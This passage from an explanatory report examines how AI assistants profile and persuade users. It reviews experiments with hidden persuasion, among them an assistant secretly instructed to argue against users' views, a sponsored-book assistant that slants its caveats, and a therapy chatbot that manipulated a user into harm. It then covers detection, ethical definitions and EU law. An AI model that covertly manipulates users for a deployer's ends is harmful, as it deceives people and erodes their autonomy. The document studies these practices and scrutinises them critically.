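In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and imagined that they used the app. They rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they noticed the pressure. But it didn't always make them more inclined to stop using the app. Their intention to stop averaged 74 out of 100 after the grab, 46 after the neutral goodbye and 43 after the hint. The hint, which kept people longest, therefore did the least damage to the app's reputation, so a company has little commercial reason to remove it.

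### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion in more ordinary use. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Many participants brought a summary of their preferences from the AI they normally used. After four weeks of getting to know the assistant, participants used it for eight more weeks and were paid for holding at least ten conversations a week during that period.

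For 1,422 of the participants, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified assistant. The researchers assigned 632 of these others to a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, and about four in five took part.

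Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the hidden argument shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point shift could be zero, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

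The hidden argument had little opportunity to persuade participants. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the treated participants' conversations, and 40% of these participants never encountered it. This was true even though the researchers tried to encourage the topic halfway through the study by adding economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. A typical mention contained only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

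The argument's rarity explains only part of the gap. Among people who did receive it, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats offered many openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but did not change their minds more.

Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but a remark about basic income could be weeks old when they measured its effect. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues dropped a planned four-week follow-up survey because the hidden effect was so small, so it is unknown how much of the 21-point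 shift would have lasted.

A smaller test during the first month suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, so the subject was certain to come up. The assistant secretly promoted a positive view to some participants and gave others a balanced one. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

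### Why are the effects so different?

The open conversation about basic income moved people by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. On the same 100-point scale, GPT-4o with a harmful hidden goal moved beliefs by about 10 points, and eight weeks of hidden argument moved them by about 1. An argument with a hidden purpose can therefore work about as well as an open one when the conversation is about the subject in question.

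Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have a firm opinion on it, and the open conversation greatly changed the views of similar people. Settled political views therefore seem unlikely to explain the weak effect of the eight weeks. The researchers expect even smaller effects on subjects where opinions are firmer.

An assistant has several advantages when it tries to influence what a user buys. The user raises the subject, asks for a recommendation and often chooses on the spot, before the assistant's influence can fade. The assistant also selects and describes the alternatives, so it can make one option look better by making the others look dull. It has much less control over what a voter knows about a policy such as basic income.

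Choices can also change more easily than beliefs. Suppose a reader would rate one novel 70 out of 100 and another 69. Raising the second rating by 2 points would reverse the choice, but the change would hardly show up in a study of beliefs. An assistant that changes a third of people's choices may therefore have changed their opinions of the books very little.

The student's choice of phone contract has most of the features that made the readers easy to steer. The student asks for advice, doesn't know the offers well and may sign up during the chat. The higher price should make the student more careful, but the book experiment tested only one kind of cheap product, so it can't show how much more careful.

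### Can software or users detect it?

Software that looks for manipulative language may miss much of this steering. When Shen and colleagues applied earlier detection methods, including the probes of Jaipersaud and colleagues, to their conversations, none of the results correlated well with how much people's beliefs had changed. This makes sense, since the same appeal to guilt may move one person and annoy another. The book assistant's flat descriptions would be even harder to catch, because they look manipulative only when someone compares them with the praise for the sponsored book.

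Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. Without profiles, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in rating ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Adding profiles raised DeepSeek's correlation to 0.42 but made little difference to the others.

Even the best of these predictions would be of limited use for an individual. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 14.3 points. People's ratings moved up or down by an average of about 15.7 points, so always predicting no change would have been almost as accurate. The correlations show that the predictions distinguished, to some extent, the conversations that had moved people more. This might help a company or regulator decide which conversations to examine.

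Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors send an assistant the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political. This could reveal a new instruction that applies to all users, but it would work less well if the assistant steered only certain users, as the therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments did. Auditors would then need test accounts with different histories and ways of responding.

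Users sometimes notice that something is wrong without knowing what. People who received the hidden arguments about basic income rated the assistant 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than other participants did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it just as much and sent it about as many messages.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied which signs of manipulation people recognise. They showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative answer and a neutral one. Participants readily noticed commercial motives, intrusive questions and false claims of authority, but often took flattery, politeness and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour. People may notice less in everyday use because they have no neutral answer to compare with.

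Most participants resisted the manipulation they recognised, but some accepted it or preferred the manipulative answer because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

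## When does adapting to a person's decisions help them, and when is it manipulation?

Adapting to how people decide can help them. An assistant can remind a forgetful user to cancel a free trial, show the full cost to someone who looks only at the first months' price, or send fewer messages when a user is busy. But a seller can use the same knowledge to make an offer when the user is least likely to think it over. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about where help ends and manipulation begins, particularly about whether influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation.

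### The case for adapting

Sunstein (2024), one of the two inventors of the nudge, argues for personalised help in *Brave New World?*. He starts with nudges that treat everyone alike and help the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to influence people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it, although the second group needs them more. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same problem, and the average person in a large sample would pay about $1 not to see them. Home energy reports save people money on average, but some people would pay not to receive them. A nudge can therefore improve the average choice and still leave people worse off overall, if it changes the habits of those who were doing fine and makes the others feel ashamed.

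As a remedy, Sunstein proposes the "choice engine", a tool that recommends options based on people's answers to questions about themselves and their preferences. ChatGPT can already serve as one, and he was pleased with its advice on large dogs and mid-size cars. A choice engine could also correct present bias, the tendency to give one's own future less weight than any reasonable discount rate would justify.

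Sunstein cites a study of car buyers by Gillingham and colleagues as evidence of this bias. The buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4% a year, the same weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. For the student, paying €480 for the phone now saves €25 a month for two years, which is worth about €576 today at the same 4% rate. If the student valued that saving as the buyers valued fuel, it would count for €92 to €225, so the student would take the more expensive contract.

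Other studies that Sunstein cites suggest that car buyers do pay attention to fuel costs, because their choices change when petrol prices do. He also accepts that people can be too patient and miss out on good things.

Some choice engines would only list suitable options, while others would add extra clicks and "are you sure?" questions before a bad choice, or forbid it. Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom of choice. In strategy+business' *It's all Cass Sunstein's default*, he says that with a nudge "there is always an opt-out or a safety valve". Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that even choice engines that preserve this freedom steer people towards choices they would not have made on their own.

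An assistant can give much of this help without a profile. It could show everyone the two-year totals by adding one line. Profiles are more useful when a message annoys the people who don't need it, as energy reports and reminders can.

Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could build choice engines that exploit people's biases. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, its suggestions included stressing the monthly payment instead of the total price. He proposes legal limits on hidden fees and on options that are clearly worse than others on offer.

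### Influence that people cannot see

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. The paper compares manipulation with persuasion and coercion, using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. She persuades them if she argues that they will earn more commission or offers them overtime pay. She coerces them if she threatens to fire them. In both cases they understand what she is doing and decide accordingly. But if she threatens to fire them when she has no authority to do so, she manipulates them, because they misunderstand how she is influencing them.

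Lying is only one way to manipulate someone. A manipulator can also remind people of something irrelevant or mention a subject they feel guilty about. These methods work better when the manipulator knows the person's weaknesses.

Susser and colleagues also use two stories about a person who loves martinis but should not drink. In one, friends parade martinis in front of the person, who gives in. The person knows what they are doing, so it is not manipulation. In the other, friends who know the person worries about gaining weight post articles about the calories in alcohol, without revealing why. The person reads them and decides not to drink. This is manipulation, even though the decision is a better one. By this standard, an assistant that hides its influence is manipulating the person even if it means well.

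Sunstein agrees that manipulation is usually hidden but thinks hiddenness is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that the influence isn't hidden as long as people are roughly right about why the warnings are there. It would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings so that smokers would drink instead. Sunstein's own test is whether an influence sufficiently engages a person's capacity to reflect. Susser and colleagues object that this test doesn't specify how much is sufficient.

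Most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend pass the hiddenness test because they influence people openly. Nutrition labels, for example, are in plain view and help people think. Susser and colleagues worry more about the hypernudges that Yeung described, in which a system keeps adjusting to one person and can find that person's particular weaknesses. They expect such influence to be much harder to resist. Experiments so far only partly support that expectation, since personalisation added little to persuasion in the largest political studies.

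Susser and colleagues' clearest example is a Facebook document that leaked in 2017. According to an Australian newspaper, it described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless", and how advertisers could use this. The researchers have no doubt that such targeting is manipulative. Facebook denied that it targeted ads this way.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that online manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy, their ability to make decisions they recognise as their own. Manipulation can therefore harm a student even when they get a good deal.

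### Giving reasons or exploiting biases

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom were at Google DeepMind, 2024) distinguishes two methods by which an AI's output can change what people do or believe. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair how people make decisions.

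Blumenthal-Barby, who writes on bioethics, distinguishes manipulation that bypasses reason by working outside a person's awareness from manipulation that counters reason by stirring up a feeling that the person notices but that conflicts with their better judgement. A deadline can do either, since a student may sign without realising that it hurried them, or may realise it and sign anyway.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Persuading someone with good reasons can still lead to a bad outcome, as when someone persuades a carer to give a child a nutritious meal and neither knows the child is allergic to it. Manipulation is wrong in itself, even if the outcome is good, although other considerations may sometimes outweigh the wrong.

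They admit that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and also shame a client about their body. The assistant in the sponsored-book experiment is an even harder case, because it tended to add caveats only to the books nobody had paid to promote. Each caveat could have been fair on its own, but together they misled people. Anyone checking the answer sentence by sentence would probably miss this.

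### Three ways to present the phone contract

Suppose the assistant has worked out that the student looks mainly at the first payment. It could respond in one of three ways:

- It warns the student about later costs by starting with the two-year totals, but does not mention what it has inferred.
- It says "nothing to pay today" and leaves out the totals.
- It tells the student that they have asked only about today's payment, and offers a planner that shows both contracts month by month.

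| Test | Warning about later costs | Early price only | Open offer of a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden? | The costs are visible, but the profile is not | Yes | No |
| Does it bypass reason? | No | Yes | No |
| Whose goal does it serve? | The student's, if they want the lowest total | The seller's | The student's |
| Has the student agreed? | No | No | Yes, if they open the planner |

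Showing only the early price does badly on every test, even though the statement is true. The planner does best. It resembles what Jameson, in a tutorial for designers of persuasive technology, calls choice support, which helps people choose for themselves instead of leading them to a choice the persuader has already settled on. But students who rarely think ahead may not open a planner, just as calorie labels seem to do least for people with poor self-control. The warning would reach those students even if they didn't ask for it.

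The tests differ most on the warning. Susser and colleagues would probably accept it, because the student can guess why an adviser mentions the total cost. They would object if a rival phone company had paid for it. They would also have reason to object if the assistant brought up, as if by chance, a story about someone who regretted a long contract, because that would be like the friends' articles about calories, even if the student ended up with the same contract.

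Even the plain warning would fail a strict consent test, because the student never agreed to be profiled. The planner has a milder form of this problem, since the assistant must notice the pattern before it can ask about it. Whether the warning serves the student's goal also depends on facts the assistant may not know, such as whether the student has €480.

A well-meant warning may also have a downside that none of these tests measures. Delacroix and Veale, in *Smart technologies and our sense of self*, argue that a smoothly optimised environment can remove the tensions that make people question accepted practices. Similarly, a student whose assistant always points out later drawbacks may never get into the habit of asking about them.

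### Pressure in plain sight

Now suppose the assistant says, "This offer ends at midnight, and I know you hate missing out." It is openly exploiting a weakness, which Susser and colleagues do not count as manipulation. In their view, the student either could have resisted the pressure and acted for a bad reason, or could not resist it and was coerced.

Several philosophers whom Susser and colleagues discuss would disagree. Robert Noggle thinks manipulation means pushing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from an ideal, such as by creating a fear that doesn't fit the situation. Anne Barnhill counts blatant guilt trips as manipulation. Moti Gorin gives the example of an employee who openly tries to make a recovering alcoholic relapse in order to win a promotion. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition doesn't require influence to be hidden, so it would also cover the deadline.

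People seem to count open pressure as manipulation too. In De Freitas and colleagues' study of companion apps, people rated open pressure to stay as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as hidden influence, could answer that such pressure is wrong for other reasons, even if people call it manipulation. The definition still matters in practice, because a rule that only required companies to disclose their influence would allow a great deal of open pressure.

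The two definitions also differ on intention. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone means it to be hidden. But an assistant trained to make sales could learn to target people with deadlines without anyone planning it. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition covers this case because it depends on an output's likely effect on people. Susser and colleagues' broader term "manipulative practices" may partly address it, since the term covers strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. It would seem to apply to a company that noticed the pattern in its sales records and left the assistant running.

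### A profile that works for any purpose

When a profile has many uses, a person's consent to profiling is weaker evidence that they accept any particular use. Kaptein and Eckles argued in 2010 that persuasion profiles raise this problem more than ordinary preference profiles do. A music service's record of the songs a listener likes is mainly useful for recommending more music, while a persuasion profile can help a company promote almost anything.

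Suppose a student lets a study app learn which reminders get their essays in on time, and the app finds that deadlines work best. The student has agreed to this method for a goal of their own. A lender with access to the app's profile of the student could also use deadlines to sell them a loan, and the student might not think to object, because the information looks harmless in a study app.

It is uncertain how well such profiles work for purposes other than the one they were learned for. Someone who takes the stairs because an expert recommends it may still ignore an expert who recommends a loan. The general questionnaire in the snack experiment was of some use for one specific task. But Kaptein's trials with profiles learned from behaviour used them for the same purpose they were learned for, so they did not test this.

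### Can profiling work openly?

Kaptein and Eckles also argued that systems built on persuasion profiles generally do worse if they reveal that they are adapting to the person. In the two studies in *Means based adaptive persuasive systems*, Kaptein and colleagues found that people could become more likely to comply when they helped select the influence strategy, and less likely when the system disclosed that it was trying to persuade them.

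The first result suggests that profiling can be done openly. An assistant could ask the student whether they would rather hear what experts recommend or what other students chose, and remember the answer. But the student would then be choosing only how the assistant persuades them, not what it persuades them to do. If the phone company runs the assistant, both the experts and the other students may turn out to favour the €45 contract. A company interested only in sales would have reason to offer this choice without disclosing its aim.

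Lower compliance after disclosure can be good for users, since some of those who stop complying may be avoiding something they never wanted. But the effect may also be small, as it seemed to be with the "Sponsored" labels on books.

*Combining multiple influence strategies to increase consumer compliance* (Kaptein and Duplinsky, 2013) reports later experiments that give a possible reason why openness can weaken these strategies. In the first, 44 students imagined that they had survived a plane crash in northern Canada and ranked 12 items by usefulness. They then received advice and could revise their rankings. Some were told that the advice came from an arctic expert, some that it came from other successful students, and the rest that it came from both. Students who were told it came from both sources complied significantly less than those who were told it came from one.

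Kaptein and Duplinsky suggest that such strategies work best when people think little about them, and that signals that don't fit together can make people think harder. The study is weak evidence for this explanation because each group had only 10 or 12 people. Also, in one of the two groups that heard from both sources, the sources disagreed on five of the six suggestions, which would make most people hesitate. But in an online advertising campaign, a single strategy also worked better than several together.

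If the explanation is right, the version of the phone offer with two-year totals should work at least as well once the assistant explains why it is showing them, because the totals give the student something to think about. The version with a deadline, aimed at someone who hates missing out, would probably lose some of its force if the assistant explained why it was using one.

People might also benefit from seeing their own profiles. *Persuasion Profiling* raises the possibility that a profile could teach people how they make decisions, for instance by showing them that they always listen to authorities. A student who learned that they tend to give in to deadlines could decide to wait a day before signing any contract. But the article also warns that a profile could sway people into doing things they don't want to do.

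## How does European Union law treat behavioural profiling by AI assistants?

Several European Union laws apply to persuasion profiles, though none deals with them by name. Data protection law governs how a profile is made, the AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, and consumer law limits what a seller may do to win a customer. Complying with one of these laws doesn't generally excuse a company from the others, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The most relevant rules are in force as of December 2026, but the EU is working on changes to its data protection law and a replacement for its main consumer law.

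Suppose the student lives in an EU country and the phone company runs the assistant. The assistant records the student's questions and the ten-minute silence. From this record and earlier chats, it infers that the student looks mainly at the first payment and gives in to deadlines. It then writes "nothing to pay today" and "this offer ends at midnight", and the student signs the €45 contract.

### Collecting the signals

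Everything the student types while logged in is personal data under the GDPR, and so is the time each message arrives. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process such data. It can easily justify using the messages to answer a question about contracts, because the student asked it. Using the same messages to work out how the student makes decisions is another purpose, which the company has to disclose and justify separately.

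The GDPR also limits how much personal data a company may keep. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a social network may not use all the data it holds on a person for targeted ads without limits on time or type of data. A phone company that stored years of records of users' pauses in case they proved useful would face the same problem.

An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the user's device. Under Article 5(3), a company needs consent to store or read information on a user's phone or computer, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested or for transmitting a message. The rule is familiar from cookie banners, but it covers more than cookies. The Court held in *Planet49* (2019) that it also applies to information that is not personal data. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which includes the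 national regulators, adopted guidelines that extend the rule to scripts instructing a browser to send information back.

The company therefore probably needs consent to run a script that reports mouse movements, or words the student typed and deleted. It can calculate the ten-minute silence without such a script, from the times at which messages reach its own server. The ePrivacy rule probably doesn't cover this silence, which is the easiest sign of hesitation to collect in a chat, but the GDPR does.

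### Inferring the pattern

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Its examples include economic situation, preferences, reliability and behaviour, so estimating the student's planning horizon counts as profiling. The estimate is also personal data, even if it is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the Court held that personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person as well as facts.

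It is less clear whether the assistant is profiling the student if it has only learned to mention deadlines after certain questions and nobody stores an estimate. A regulator could still call this profiling, because the assistant uses the student's words to choose the reply most likely to persuade them, and the definition depends on what a system does with data, not on whether it creates a record.

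For this kind of profiling, the company would probably rely on consent or on its "legitimate interests". Consent must be specific and informed, so a ticked box marked "improve my experience" would hardly cover a search for the user's weak spots. To rely on legitimate interests, a company must show that it needs the data for a lawful purpose and that the person's own interests do not outweigh that purpose. The GDPR's preamble says that direct marketing may qualify. But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that Facebook users could not reasonably expect Meta to process their data for personalised ads without their consent, even though the service was free. Someone asking about phone contracts has, if anything, less reason to expect the seller to assess how patient they are.

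Companies may find it easier to rely on legitimate interests in future. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The part on AI is now law, but the part on data is not. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it includes a new Article 88 bis, under which companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests. Many already rely on that ground for training, although lawyers have disputed whether they may. "Operating" an AI system might include drawing conclusions about its users, so the phone company would have a stronger case for relying on it, though it would still have to weigh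 the student's interests against its own.

The member states did reject one change that could have mattered more, a revision of the GDPR's definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They would also change the rule on devices to make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking for cookie consent again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and any of this may change before then.

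### When an inference reveals something sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, and data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation. A company may process such data only in a few situations, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

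The Court interprets this list broadly. In 2022 it ruled, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that publishing the name of a person's partner can reveal sexual orientation and so falls under Article 9. Two years later, in *Lindenapotheke*, it held that an online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies is health data, even if the customer may be buying them for someone else. Data can therefore fall under Article 9 even when the sensitive inference drawn from it is only probable.

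How the GDPR treats a decision pattern depends largely on what else the pattern reveals. If the assistant concludes from late-night spending that the student may have a gambling disorder, it has inferred something about health, which is one of the GDPR's special categories of data. "Gives in to deadlines" and "looks mainly at the first payment" reveal nothing in those categories, so the GDPR treats them like any other personal data, much as Meta's and OpenAI's advertising policies do.

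### Seeing the profile and objecting to it

Article 15 entitles the student to a copy of their data, including estimates the company has made about them. The 80 ChatGPT users in the study of memories used this right to obtain their files. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than protecting the person's data, and a company might argue that requests made for paid research have such a purpose.

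The student can also object under Article 21. If the company relies on legitimate interests, it must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. That exception doesn't apply to direct marketing, so the company must stop both the marketing and the related profiling. The GDPR doesn't define direct marketing, but an assistant's sales pitch to one identified customer looks very much like it.

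The right to object is probably the student's strongest right, because it requires no proof of harm or manipulation. But it is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a profile exists. The company must mention profiling in its privacy notice and draw attention to this right, but it doesn't have to attach a warning to the sentence about midnight.

### Is a nudge an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Two rulings on credit scores have broadened the article's scope.

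SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, each company could say the other was responsible, and neither would be accountable for the result.

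In the second case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. In February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A formula alone is not enough, but it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the agency claims that the explanation would expose trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides what the customer may see.

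If the phone company had refused our student a contract because of a score, these rulings would apply directly. They are harder to apply to a nudge, because the student, not the software, decides to sign. One could argue that the software's choice of message is itself a decision, since the Court reads "decision" broadly. But the message must also affect the student about as much as a refusal of credit would, and it cost them only €120 over two years.

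The EU's data protection regulators said in guidelines revised in 2018 that targeted advertising typically does not have such an effect, but that it can, depending partly on how intrusive the profiling is and whether the advertiser uses knowledge of a person's vulnerabilities. Their example is someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing ads for high-interest loans, signs up and goes further into debt. By that reasoning, Article 22 would be more likely to cover the lender who buys the study app's profile than the seller of phones.

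The right to an explanation clearly applies to decisions under Article 22. If a nudge isn't such a decision, the student can probably still obtain the company's estimate that they give in to deadlines, but may not learn how the company reached it.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission adopted guidelines on them, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes as non-binding. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, kept the existing bans and added two, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It also gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*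 (2026).

Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation only if every element of a long definition is present. The first element is a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A midnight deadline that the company made up is deceptive, but it is less clear whether a real deadline qualifies when the assistant mentions it because this student gives in to deadlines. The guidelines list tailoring highly persuasive messages to a person's data or weaknesses as a possible manipulative technique. But Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that they also call personalised ads based on preferences "not inherently manipulative", provided that the ads comply with data protection, consumer and platform law. The company could not safely rely on that statement, because a weakness for deadlines is not a preference in the way that a liking for good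 cameras is.

Under the guidelines, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply when a system learns such techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback, even if nobody intended it to. The simulated therapy chatbot of Williams and colleagues fits this description fairly well. This reading also avoids the difficulty that philosophers have with manipulation that has no manipulator.

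The technique must also materially distort behaviour, which means it must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and cause a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is nearly impossible to prove for one student but easier for a large group, because the company may have compared customers who saw the deadline with customers who didn't. The sponsored-book experiment, which compared persuasion with placement alone, shows what such evidence would look like.

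Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Financial harm counts. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are. A student who overpays by €120 over two years, and who can cancel within 14 days, probably hasn't suffered significant harm. If 100,000 students each overpay by that amount, they lose €12 million together. The article mentions harm to a "group of persons", so an authority might add up the losses, but no court has settled whether small losses to many people are enough. The therapy chatbot that told a recovering user to take methamphetamine would meet this condition through the harm to that user alone.

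Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists examples the Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm, including a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence would object to that system, but the AI Act allows it because its ban requires harm. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* quotes a commentator, Antunes, who raises the practical objection that ethical influence and manipulation work through similar mechanisms, and that people often can't tell which one they experienced until afterwards.

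### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability, distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, even if it uses no manipulative technique. But the vulnerability must stem from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, as EPR, a network of disability service providers, explains in its summary.

Giving in to deadlines is not one of these, but being short of money might be. The Act's preamble mentions extreme poverty, and the guidelines add that a temporary situation such as over-indebtedness can count, whereas loneliness, which anyone may experience, generally does not. The assistant would come closer to breaking this ban if it pushed "nothing to pay today" because it knew of the student's debt than if it did so because the student is impatient, though the chat would look the same in both cases.

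### Emotion recognition and talking to a machine

The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which include data about how a person moves or behaves physically. Under the guidelines, this definition covers a system that infers an emotion from the rhythm of someone's keystrokes, but not one that infers it from the words alone. It would probably also cover the chatbot in Wei and colleagues' experiment, which read people's heart rate and pupil size. A ten-minute gap between messages is less like keystroke rhythm than like the words, so inferring an emotion from it would probably fall outside the definition.

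Emotion recognition is illegal in workplaces and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A phone shop may use it but must tell the people exposed to it. Emotion recognition also counts as a high-risk use of AI. The stricter duties for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027.

Separately, since 2 August 2026, providers of all AI assistants have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the Omnibus delayed only a related rule on invisible marks in AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market, which had until 2 December to comply. This disclosure would not help the student much, because they would learn that the assistant is a machine but not that it favours certain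 offers. The AI Act contains no general duty to reveal that.

### Does the Digital Services Act reach a chatbot?

Three articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA) seem well suited to behavioural profiling by AI assistants. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. Articles 26 and 28 forbid ads based on profiling with sensitive data and on profiling of minors, respectively.

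These rules apply only to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store what users provide and disseminate it to the public. The phone company's assistant is almost certainly not a platform, because its conversations are private. ChatGPT probably isn't one either when used for ordinary chats, though features for publishing content could make part of the service a platform.

An assistant built into a social network is in a different position, because the DSA can apply to it through that platform. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened a DSA investigation into the use of Grok on X, although it concerned sexualised images, not persuasion. The DSA also imposes duties on very large search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million in 2025, by OpenAI's own count. Once the Commission designates a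 search engine as very large, its provider must assess and reduce risks, including those to consumers. Article 25 would still not apply to it, because search engines are not platforms.

Article 25 might not apply even to a platform in the student's case. The article excludes practices that the GDPR or the law on unfair commercial practices already covers, and the latter usually covers talking a consumer into a contract.

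### Unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to every trader who deals with consumers in the EU, whatever technology they use. Its blacklist bans some practices in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time in order to rush the customer. If the phone company's offer doesn't end at midnight, telling a customer that it does to rush them is banned whether or not the company profiled them.

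"Nothing to pay today" is true, so the student would have to show that the company hid something important. The directive bans leaving out information that consumers need, or presenting it unclearly, if this makes the average consumer decide differently. The Consumer Rights Directive requires the company to state the price before the student signs online, which for a fixed-rate subscription means the monthly cost. The company may be able to comply by stating €45 a month for 24 months without showing the total of €1,080, and it would argue that the average consumer can work out the total.

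If the assistant instead offers €20 off because the student hesitated, the company must disclose that it personalised the price through automated decision-making. It does not have to reveal what it inferred or whether other customers pay less.

The case with the real deadline is the hardest. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans aggressive practices, including "undue influence", which means using a position of power to put pressure on a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. In guidance published in 2021, the Commission says that using information about a consumer's vulnerabilities can amount to undue influence. It also says a court may assess a highly personalised practice from the point of view of the one person who experienced it rather than the average consumer. The ban suits the student's case better than anything in the AI Act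 because it doesn't require significant harm, though the Commission's guidance doesn't bind courts.

The Court of Justice has moved a little in the same direction. *Compass Banca* (2024) concerned an Italian lender that offered customers insurance together with a loan. The Court accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. It also held that offering the two products together is not automatically unfair, and left the national court to examine the circumstances. If a company had tested the effect of its deadline on thousands of customers, the results would provide much of the evidence a national court needs for that examination.

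### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. According to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the existing rules predate the data economy, influencers and personalisation. Apple, Google, TikTok and others had said in the public consultation that existing law already deals with the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, concedes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it often does, but argues that deceptive designs spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments.

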